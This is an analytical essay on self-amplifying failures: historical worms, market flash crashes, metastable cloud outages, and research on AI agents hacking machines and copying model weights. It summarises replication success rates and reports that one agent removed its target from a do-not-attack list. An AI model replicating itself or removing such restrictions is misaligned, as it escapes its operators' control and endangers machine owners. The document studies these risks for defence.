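A designer with the code could have predicted how Witty would end, and outsiders did predict it during the outbreak. eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* quoted an analysis by the security firm Lurhq, which expected the worm to disappear eventually, along with the affected systems. The forecast was correct but didn't help the owners of those systems. Slammer's designer could also have predicted that the copies would fill their own connections.

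Outside brakes are much harder to predict because they depend on what people notice and whom they can reach. WannaCry's code contained a way to stop it from the beginning, but this took effect only when someone happened to register a web address. It is not enough to show that a new kind of failure must end, because it may reach most of its targets first. Code Red, Slammer and Witty all did, even though their endings were predictable.

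### Estimating the damage from the next worm

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI made such attacks easier again. They consider only worms that damage data, and count only economic losses.

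They identify one main bottleneck, which is developing what they call an elite exploit. This is code that can take over a computer remotely, with high privileges and no action by the victim, through software on more than 10 million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both attacks came within two months of the leak, which suggests that the rest of the work was comparatively easy.

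Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think that with modest changes to the code, the worst versions of these attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry did far less damage than that partly because it contained a kill switch, which its makers had apparently included by accident.

To estimate future risk, they built a model from three quantities: how many attackers could develop such a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Unless told otherwise, they were to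 assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

In the second world, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The model, which counts only the first major attack, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These figures are rough, and Halstead and Righetti treat them as order-of-magnitude guides. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about the willingness of states and the abilities of mid-level attackers. They had also read an earlier version of the report, so their broad agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

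The median expert in the survey expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a dramatic improvement in developing exploits in 2026, Halstead and Righetti called both forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they did not think AI had met their threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public. But they found it hard to rule out that an equally capable model would meet it if it were freely downloadable and had no safeguards.

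In this scenario, AI mainly changes how often outbreaks start. More people could release a worm whose R is already far above 1, even if each worm spread no faster than NotPetya. One policy in the survey would give trusted defenders access to a new model four months before its public release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and the history of worms supports their doubt. Slammer infected at least 75,000 unpatched machines about six months after the patch was released.

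### What the record leaves out

Researchers study the worms that spread. A worm that died out after three machines probably left no trace, so researchers can't tell from the record what share of released worms spread widely. That share may be small, as it was for the early PC viruses. The first Code Red is a rare documented near-failure, and it might have attracted little study if its successor hadn't infected 359,000 machines a week later.

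The counts are uncertain even for famous worms. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red but never more than 143,000 at once. Many computers received a new address each time they connected, so one machine could be counted a dozen times. Witty's count of 12,000 may instead be too low. The security company F-Secure thought so because Witty corrupted many machines almost as soon as it infected them, before outsiders could see them.

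The record may also make fast worms look less dangerous than they are. Code Red did little lasting damage to the machines it infected, and its attack on the White House website was easy to disable because it targeted a fixed numerical address. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, concluded that the Internet's stability depended on luck to an uncomfortable degree.

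The best-measured worms, Code Red, Slammer and Witty, are in one respect the least suitable guides to AI. They found most of their victims by trying random addresses, whereas AI agents mostly contact people and programs they already have some connection with. Morris's worm and Shai-Hulud are closer matches, because Morris's worm read its host's lists of known or trusted machines and Shai-Hulud used the access that developers already had. However, neither has a measured growth rate like those for Code Red and Slammer.

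The worms also relied on methods that their creators had chosen in advance. Nimda, which spread in September 2001, used at least five, including back doors left by another worm, so it could get past a defence that blocked only one. But it could not add new methods, so a machine was permanently safe from Nimda once its owner had blocked them all. An AI-driven worm that could find new flaws as it spread would keep adding to its targets, and a patch would protect a machine only until the worm found another way in. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that can rewrite themselves in this way from their estimates.

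## What market crashes and cloud outages show about feedback loops

A worm grows by copying itself, while market crashes and cloud outages can grow when the effect of a failure feeds back into its cause. These failures have no separate cases to count, so the relevant measure is loop gain instead of R. Eisen could work out the loop gain behind the $23 million book from two sellers' prices. This is harder for markets and data centres because they have more links, some of which change strength during a failure.

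### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) contains the findings of its joint investigation with another regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The programme was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

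The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades all counted as volume, and higher volume made the fund's programme sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this as the feedback behind the crash.

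That loop was probably not self-amplifying on its own. Each contract the fund sold would have had to generate more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute to make the programme sell more than one further contract (0.09 × 11.1 = 1). If each sale generated five, the loop gain would be 0.45, and the fund's selling would level off at about 1.8 times its original rate. The trading records don't show how much trading would have happened without the fund's sales, so we can't calculate the actual gain from them.

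In a second loop, falling prices triggered sales that lowered prices further. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Suppose selling 100 contracts lowers the price by one tick, the smallest amount it can move, and each tick triggers stop-loss orders for another 50. The loop gain is 0.5, and the fall soon ends. If three-quarters of the buyers then leave, selling 100 contracts lowers the price by four ticks and triggers orders for 200. The gain is now 2, even though traders have placed the same stop-loss orders as before.

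By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and so many buyers had left that the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, as they do when a chain of stop-loss orders threatens to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. Prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4%.

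But the fund kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, faster than before and while prices were rising. Since the pause didn't stop the original seller, it probably worked by giving buyers time to return, so that each sale moved the price less.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Trading in individual shares remained disrupted, partly because many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved sharply. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Buyers returned as firms checked their data and resumed trading, and most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

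### What the fast traders did and did not cause

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records of E-mini trades from May 3 to 6 that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. It classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders on the day of the crash, and these made up 29% of the volume. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower traders who also bought and sold through the day, whom the paper calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts.

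In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These traders often take the last few contracts available at the current price just before the price moves. On the three days before the crash, they made 58% of the purchases that took the last 100 contracts before a price rise, but only 34% of all purchases from existing sell offers. In a calm market, this brings the price change forward by only a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner. Prices become more volatile, and the traders then act faster still. Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

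The version Kirilenko and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Finance* is more cautious about causes. They found no significant change in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices while the market fell, but they did find one for market makers. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change among high-frequency traders.

These traders could have been part of the loop even if the pattern stayed the same, just as bordeebook's unchanging rule was part of the loop that priced the fly book. An investigator who looks only for unusual behaviour by one participant can miss a loop in which everyone follows their normal rules.

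### Trading halts as brakes

IFM (2011), a financial education institute, points out that the pause in Chicago began exactly when the E-mini reached its low for the day. That is encouraging, but one case can't show that the price would otherwise have kept falling. Within weeks, US regulators extended the idea to individual shares, pausing trading for five minutes if a large company's shares moved 10% in five minutes. In their 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues also favoured short pauses followed by an auction, because traders then have to submit their orders together instead of racing to act first.

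A halt has a lasting effect only if something changes while trading is stopped. If the buyers are still absent when the market reopens, the loop gain is still above 1 and the fall continues.

A halt can even strengthen the loop. Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell first, which brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. On January 4, 2016, China began halting share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on January 7, within half an hour of the market opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day and cited the magnet effect as one reason.

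The Chinese case isn't conclusive either, because prices might have fallen as far without the rule. But it differed from the Chicago pause in ways that made a rush to sell more likely. Traders in China could see the market approaching the thresholds, and a seller who was too late might have to wait until the next day. E-mini traders could not see the stop-loss orders that would set off a pause, and being too late delayed them by five seconds. A shared limit on AI agents could also cause a rush if the agents, or the people who configure them, expect to be cut off and send requests early.

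### Knight Capital: a runaway process without a loop

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without any feedback loop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on this function. When customers' orders arrived that morning with the switch set, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function.

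The old function filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller ones. A counter was supposed to stop it once the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while filling 212 customer orders.

None of those trades caused another. The server would have kept sending orders whatever happened to the earlier ones, so the loss grew roughly in proportion to time, averaging about $10 million a minute. Stopping the server halfway through would have prevented about half the loss. If the loss had instead doubled every five minutes, stopping it halfway through would have prevented about 96%.

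The trades moved prices by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks. If the old function had sent more orders in response to those movements, the failure could have become a feedback loop.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running the old function too. Unwanted orders went out faster, but one order still did not cause the next. The failure was self-limiting in the sense that R was zero, but it would not have stopped by itself, because the counter that used to stop the old function was in the wrong place.

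Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

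### Failures that outlast their cause

Disconnecting Knight's servers was enough to end the faulty trading, but some failures continue even after engineers have repaired the original fault. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call these *metastable failures*. A temporary shock, the *trigger*, pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop, the *sustaining effect*, keeps it there. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary overload, in which the system recovers once the shock has passed.

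Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a client gets no answer within a few seconds, it tries again, up to four attempts in all. A fault slows the service for a minute, and a queue builds up. Once the wait exceeds the clients' time limit, each request turns into four attempts, and the service receives 2,800 attempts a second. Engineers repair the fault and capacity returns to 1,000, but the queue keeps growing, and the service spends all its time on attempts that have already timed out.

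The fault was the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect. The load soon stops growing because it cannot exceed four times its normal level, but the failure continues. To drain the queue while clients are still retrying, the operator has to cut new requests to below 250 a second (250 × 4 = 1,000), far less than the 700 the service handled easily before the fault.

At a normal load below 250, the service would recover by itself from any brief fault. Between 250 and 1,000, a large enough shock can leave it stuck. An operator who watches only whether requests succeed would see no difference between the two ranges until the shock came.

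Retrying makes sense for one client with one lost message. Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause of metastable failures is often a feature like this, which makes a system more efficient or reliable, so the cause is hard to find by looking for defective parts. Their examples came from Facebook, but *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 cases in public incident reports from 11 organisations, large and small. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were also metastable failures. Public reports cover only the incidents that companies chose to describe, so these figures show that the problem is widespread but don't measure how often it occurs.

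On Marc's Blog (2021), the engineer Marc Brooker praises the work of Bronson and colleagues but thinks they overstate its novelty, because control engineers, operations researchers and people who study health care knew of such problems before the name existed.

### How retries multiply

Retries become more dangerous when several layers of software make them independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, gives an example with three layers that each try up to four times. Suppose a web page calls one server, which calls a second, which calls a database that has failed. The second server tries the database four times. The first server calls the second up to four times, which makes 16 attempts. The web page calls the first server up to four times, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

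All 64 attempts occur only if every attempt fails. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, one click causes an average of two attempts. If the chance is 10%, the average is ten. A test with mild faults would therefore show little amplification. The load would be highest when the database was least able to handle it.

AI agents can add another layer of retries. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that reaches its usage limit and tries again. The retries also hit the limit, so the agent spends the rest of the session using up the customer's allowance and completes none of the work. The blog recommends letting only one layer of software retry, with a total of two or three retries for the whole chain.

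If only one layer could retry, up to three times, the 64 attempts would fall to four. But four attempts per request were enough to keep the service in the earlier example stuck. Limiting retries to a share of traffic works better there. If clients may retry only 10% of requests, 700 requests become at most 770 attempts, and the queue drains. A token bucket can enforce such a limit by giving each client a small stock of retries that refills slowly.

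A circuit breaker, a cruder brake, cuts off all traffic to a service when, for example, more than 10% of requests fail. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* warns that this can lengthen recovery, because it also blocks requests that the service could have handled.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, a fault in Virginia started an AWS disruption that lasted more than 14 hours, although engineers fixed the fault itself in less than three. The fault affected DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of the software that updates DynamoDB's addresses interfered with each other at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. One overwrote a new list of addresses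 with an old one, and the other then deleted the old list as out of date. This left no addresses, so programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., which removed the trigger. By then the outage had disrupted a second system, which manages the very large number of physical machines that run AWS's rented virtual servers. This system can start new virtual servers on a machine only while it holds a *lease* for that machine, a temporary record that it has to renew every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so the leases had gradually expired during the outage.

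When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that its attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the longer queue caused more attempts to time out. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As in the retry example, the program worked constantly on attempts that took too long to succeed.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the management program at 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after they had removed the trigger. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the program had leases on all the machines. Limiting incoming work also meant rejecting customers' requests for new servers, and engineers did not start relaxing the limits until 11:23.

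The next delay came from a program that sends network settings to new virtual servers. It had a large backlog, and until it caught up, new servers started without a working connection. Engineers reduced its load, and it was back to normal by 10:36. AWS says the backlog took hours to clear, but in this case it describes nothing that made the backlog add to itself.

However, the backlog helped start another loop in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. An automatic health check removes servers that appear to have failed. It began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the test and was removed, then passed the next test and came back. Removing and restoring equipment increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down, and the delays caused it to remove still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off the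 automatic removal, which allowed all the healthy equipment to return.

AWS has since made plans to slow the load-balancer loop by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks. It will also restrict incoming work to the systems that distribute data such as network settings, based on how much work is already waiting. It announced no new limit for the lease loop, only an additional test of how the lease program recovers.

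### Diagnosing a new failure

To tell whether a failure amplifies itself, an investigator can trace its consequences link by link and see whether any of them lead back to the cause. A rapidly rising total isn't enough to show this, as Knight's 4 million trades demonstrate. A more informative test is to change the amount of failure and watch the rate at which new failure appears. Twice as many completed trades would not have made Knight's server send orders faster, but twice as many expired leases would have given AWS's management program a longer queue and more timeouts. The test has to include the links between components, because retries, health checks and firms' own trading pauses each looked like protection in isolation.

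To test directly whether a loop persists without its trigger, engineers can cause a brief fault in a copy of the system, remove it and see whether the problem continues. The load has to be realistic, since the service in the retry example would pass at 200 requests a second and could fail at 700. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and imitation services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable, and Haeberlen's model has a similar aim. These methods work best when engineers already suspect a particular loop. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to build systems that resist metastable failures nobody has thought of.

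Whether a brake is faster than the loop depends on how long it takes to notice the failure, agree on a response and carry it out. During the flash crash, the price fell for only 13 minutes, too short a time for a committee to meet, but the exchange's computers could act at once. AWS's engineers took almost two hours to find an effective brake for the lease problem, but it still worked because the restarts cleared the queues that kept the loop going. A late brake may need to be much stronger, though. Once a loop has levelled off, an operator may have to cut the load far below its normal level. In the retry example, returning from 2,800 attempts a second to the usual 700 requests would leave the service just as stuck.

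## Judging failures that copy programs or model weights

When an AI system copies itself to other computers, each copy is a separate case, so the right measure is again R rather than loop gain. To make another copy, the system has to reach a new machine, gain control of it, install the model there and get it running. The new copy then has to be able to repeat these steps.

Here the fan-out is the number of machines a copy tries during its lifetime, and the adoption probability is its chance of completing every step on each one. Suppose a copy tries three machines and each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time. It has a 41% chance of completing all four steps on each machine, so R is about 1.2. If installing the model succeeds only 20% of the time, R falls to 0.3 and the spread dies out, unless copies try enough additional machines to compensate. R also falls if the copies are less capable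 than the original. If half of them never try to spread, an R of 1.2 becomes 0.6.

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this chain. In each, the researchers supplied some of the links, so the results apply only to the links the AI had to complete.

### Installing and running the model

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) paired each of 32 models with the same agent software and told each system to replicate itself in a new container, which works like a lightweight virtual machine. They allowed the system to use the container and included its passkey in the instruction. The container had a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Each system had to work out the rest, including which software was missing. A trial succeeded if the new copy was running and answered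 a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded seven times. One successful model had only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), few enough to run on a mid-range PC. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. The forum critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* also found statistical gaps in an earlier paper from the same university.

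The researchers had already provided access to the new machine, and each trial ended once the copy answered. The success rates therefore measure installing and running a model. Nobody checked whether a copy could make another copy.

### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, also required the agent to break into the new machine. The target ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easy flaw. The application stored login details for the whole machine, and the machine had no intrusion detection or other defences. The prompt named the target and instructed the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model and its agent software. The agent had to find the flaw itself and decide how to transfer the files.

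The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The success rates below exclude the many runs in which models refused the task.

| Model | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
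| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |

On these easy targets, almost all of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 copies.

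Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is little help in estimating R, because its copies were Qwen models and would have spread at Qwen's rate of 19%. At that rate, a copy would have to attack at least six machines like this one for R to exceed 1. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make six attempts within a day if it could find six suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs. They didn't test this step, since the agent already had the target's name.

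### Repeating the process

Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by saving the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and starting new runs from there against targets with different flaws. The success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Over the same rounds, the share of runs that gained full control rose from 64% to 94% and then 96%, so the additional failures happened during copying. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need about 16 suitable targets to keep R above 1.

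They also ran a chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines in turn, and each copy started the next attack. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The run shows that the model can complete such a chain, but one completed chain doesn't show how often it would succeed. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, this model's rate in the main test, only about one attempt in 28 would complete all three.

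If each copy attacks only one target, the chain cannot grow. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let copies spread freely through an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had security software, and each could reach all the others. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, along with specialised software from the researchers that guided its attacks and handled much of the copying. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chains reached seven generations.

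A single attempt usually failed, but other copies could try again where one had failed. Of 954 attempts across all runs, the worm identified the right flaw in 785, gained full control in 346 and started a working copy in 306, a success rate of 32%. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 69% of the time. Retries can therefore make up for a low success rate, provided the failed attempts don't alert anyone.

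The worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, and it took about five days to reach half the network. With R well above 1, one would expect early growth to be exponential. It may not have been because the network was small, or because the copies in these experiments did not run their own models. They sent requests to a shared pool of GPUs outside the network, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, however many copies there were. A fixed pool could limit growth as bandwidth limited Slammer.

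In a separate experiment, Guan and colleagues tested whether the worm could set up its own model on a machine with a GPU. Given full access to such machines, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that this worm could sustain itself on captured hardware therefore comes from two experiments, neither of which shows the whole process.

### Cheap devices instead of data centres

If a model needs a data-centre GPU, it can install itself on only a small fraction of the world's computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could run on household devices instead. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it.

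*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a target required 300 answers of 200 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need almost two days to write them. A copy of this model would also have to take over 15 more boxes before it could run a second copy. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to have a doubling time of days.

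The researchers tested spreading in a separate experiment on a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. They started the worm on one machine and told it to spread to the others, which required no login. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Gemma model that ran on the TV boxes is in this size range, where models could not yet complete the whole process.

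Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

One of their results would matter even if the projection is wrong. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. With the other links unchanged, that would multiply R by almost 1.9, enough to raise it from 0.6 to 1.1. A tester who stopped after the first generation would class such a failure as self-limiting. Results got worse in Palisade's later rounds, so a tester can't assume that the first generation is typical.

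### Which limits are weakening

Models have improved most clearly at avoiding errors over long chains of steps. With the same target and instructions, the success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Open-weight models have improved too. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Small gains at each step can greatly improve the overall success rate. If four steps each improve from 60% to 80%, the chance of completing all of them more than triples. Very small models still make elementary mistakes. Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model a list of three household devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and did not exist.

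The size of the weights is also becoming less of an obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, whereas the whole Slammer worm fitted into one packet. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. However, the best open-weight model in Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, is less than a quarter of the size and needs one GPU instead of two.

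Few of the machines an attacker could reach have GPUs so far, but a worm may not need one on every machine. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies on ordinary machines send their requests to copies that have GPUs. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs. If the worm captured those five as often as it captured the others, and set up a model at the rate in the separate test, it would end up with two or three working GPUs. By the researchers' capacity figures, these could handle roughly 7 to 14 requests at a time, which is close to what the shared pool provided. But the pool was available from the start, and a real worm would have to capture its GPUs first, so Guan and colleagues say their spreading times may be optimistic.

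Patching still works, but it has to happen sooner. Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With public advisories to read, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. It did not discover any of the flaws itself, so patches would have protected owners who could get them in time, but in one case a working attack was public before most versions of Linux had a patch. R also depends heavily on the share of machines that are vulnerable. If only one machine in a hundred had a usable flaw, a worm with the same 32% success rate would produce one copy for about every 310 machines it tried. It would probably give up quickly on machines without a usable flaw, but each attempt would still take time and could raise an alarm.

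The claim that the worms have become harder to notice has the least evidence. Large transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning can all reveal a copy. Air and colleagues argue that detection would be difficult because AI companies routinely move large models around and the agents in their study did not use one fixed method of transfer. This is plausible for a company that trains models, but a 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out at a dental practice, which probably also lacks a suitable GPU. None of the four studies included a defender who was watching and could respond. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls their work stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that patching, isolating machines, dividing up the network and revoking login credentials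 would still cut off the worm's routes.

### Who can switch the copies off

An agent can copy its software to a thousand machines and still depend on one company's servers for its model. Pan and colleagues left such agents out of their main test because the original and its copies would all stop if OpenAI shut down the server. The company can stop every copy at once without knowing where the machines are, but it needs to recognise which accounts the copies are using. That is harder if they use stolen access keys, as Guan and colleagues suggest future worms might.

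No company has this brake for an open-weight model that runs on captured machines. Each copy holds the weights, so someone has to find and disable enough copies, or protect enough targets, to bring R below 1. A partial exception is a worm that downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine, as some of Palisade's agents did without being prompted. Hugging Face might be able to block such a worm, much as GitHub could remove the packages that carried Shai-Hulud. But many people download the same models for ordinary work, and a copy that already had the weights could still pass them on directly.

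A hosted agent can also start an outbreak that its developer cannot stop. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on a small scale when it installed Qwen on another machine. Anthropic could have cut off Opus at any moment, but the Qwen copy would have kept running. A developer's control over its own model therefore limits the outbreaks that model can start, but it lowers R only if the copies still need that model.

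The main experiment did not test Guan and colleagues' claim that their worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, though the design may allow for that. In the experiment, copies sent their requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first machine, which forwarded them to the shared pool. Disconnecting that machine would have left all the others without a model. Even in the full design, copies on ordinary machines can do little once the last captured GPU is gone, so defenders should look for the GPU machines first.

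Built-in stops are less dependable for AI worms than for older worms. WannaCry's kill switch worked because the copies could not edit their own code. Guan and colleagues gave their worm a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times the agent found the list and removed the address it was targeting. The attempts failed because the agent could not reach a second barrier on the computer that hosted the virtual machines.

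Slow growth helps defenders only if they use the extra time. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one infection would grow to about 1,000 in a month and a million in two, as long as there were enough targets. A response team would have far longer to act than it had with Slammer, which doubled in seconds. But household devices have millions of separate owners, and many computers infected with Conficker stayed infected for years.

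### The dispute over realism

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, called the Anthropic experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers had started the agents with their own software, had given them direct instructions to spread, and had left the target machines without a login. Kurtzer argued that even with these advantages, the experiment failed to show what its headline suggested.

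The researchers acknowledge much of this. Saxton quotes the paper's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and notes that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the machines had no login. The headline also says only that models "may" be capable of replicating. The disagreement is mostly about whether a test on unprotected machines is worth announcing. I think the test is useful for the steps it covers, because a model that cannot set itself up on an unprotected machine will not do so on a protected one. The test does not estimate how often a model would get into a protected machine.

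Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications, unlike theirs, rarely store login details for the whole machine. They reply that AI is getting better at breaking in anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens afterwards. Guan and colleagues likewise say that their network tests how well the worm reasons about realistic flaws, not whether it could find rare targets or survive active defence. Both replies are fair, but they leave R in real networks unknown. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolates the spread by assuming, as the critics dispute, that agents would be as effective in the real world as in the tests.

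The tests may also understate some links. Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for replication or tailor the agent software to particular open-weight models, and Guan and colleagues used a 2025 model small enough for one GPU. An attacker could improve on both setups. Results can depend on how researchers divide up the task. Black, Stickland and colleagues scored the component skills separately in RepliBench and found that models passed many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat.

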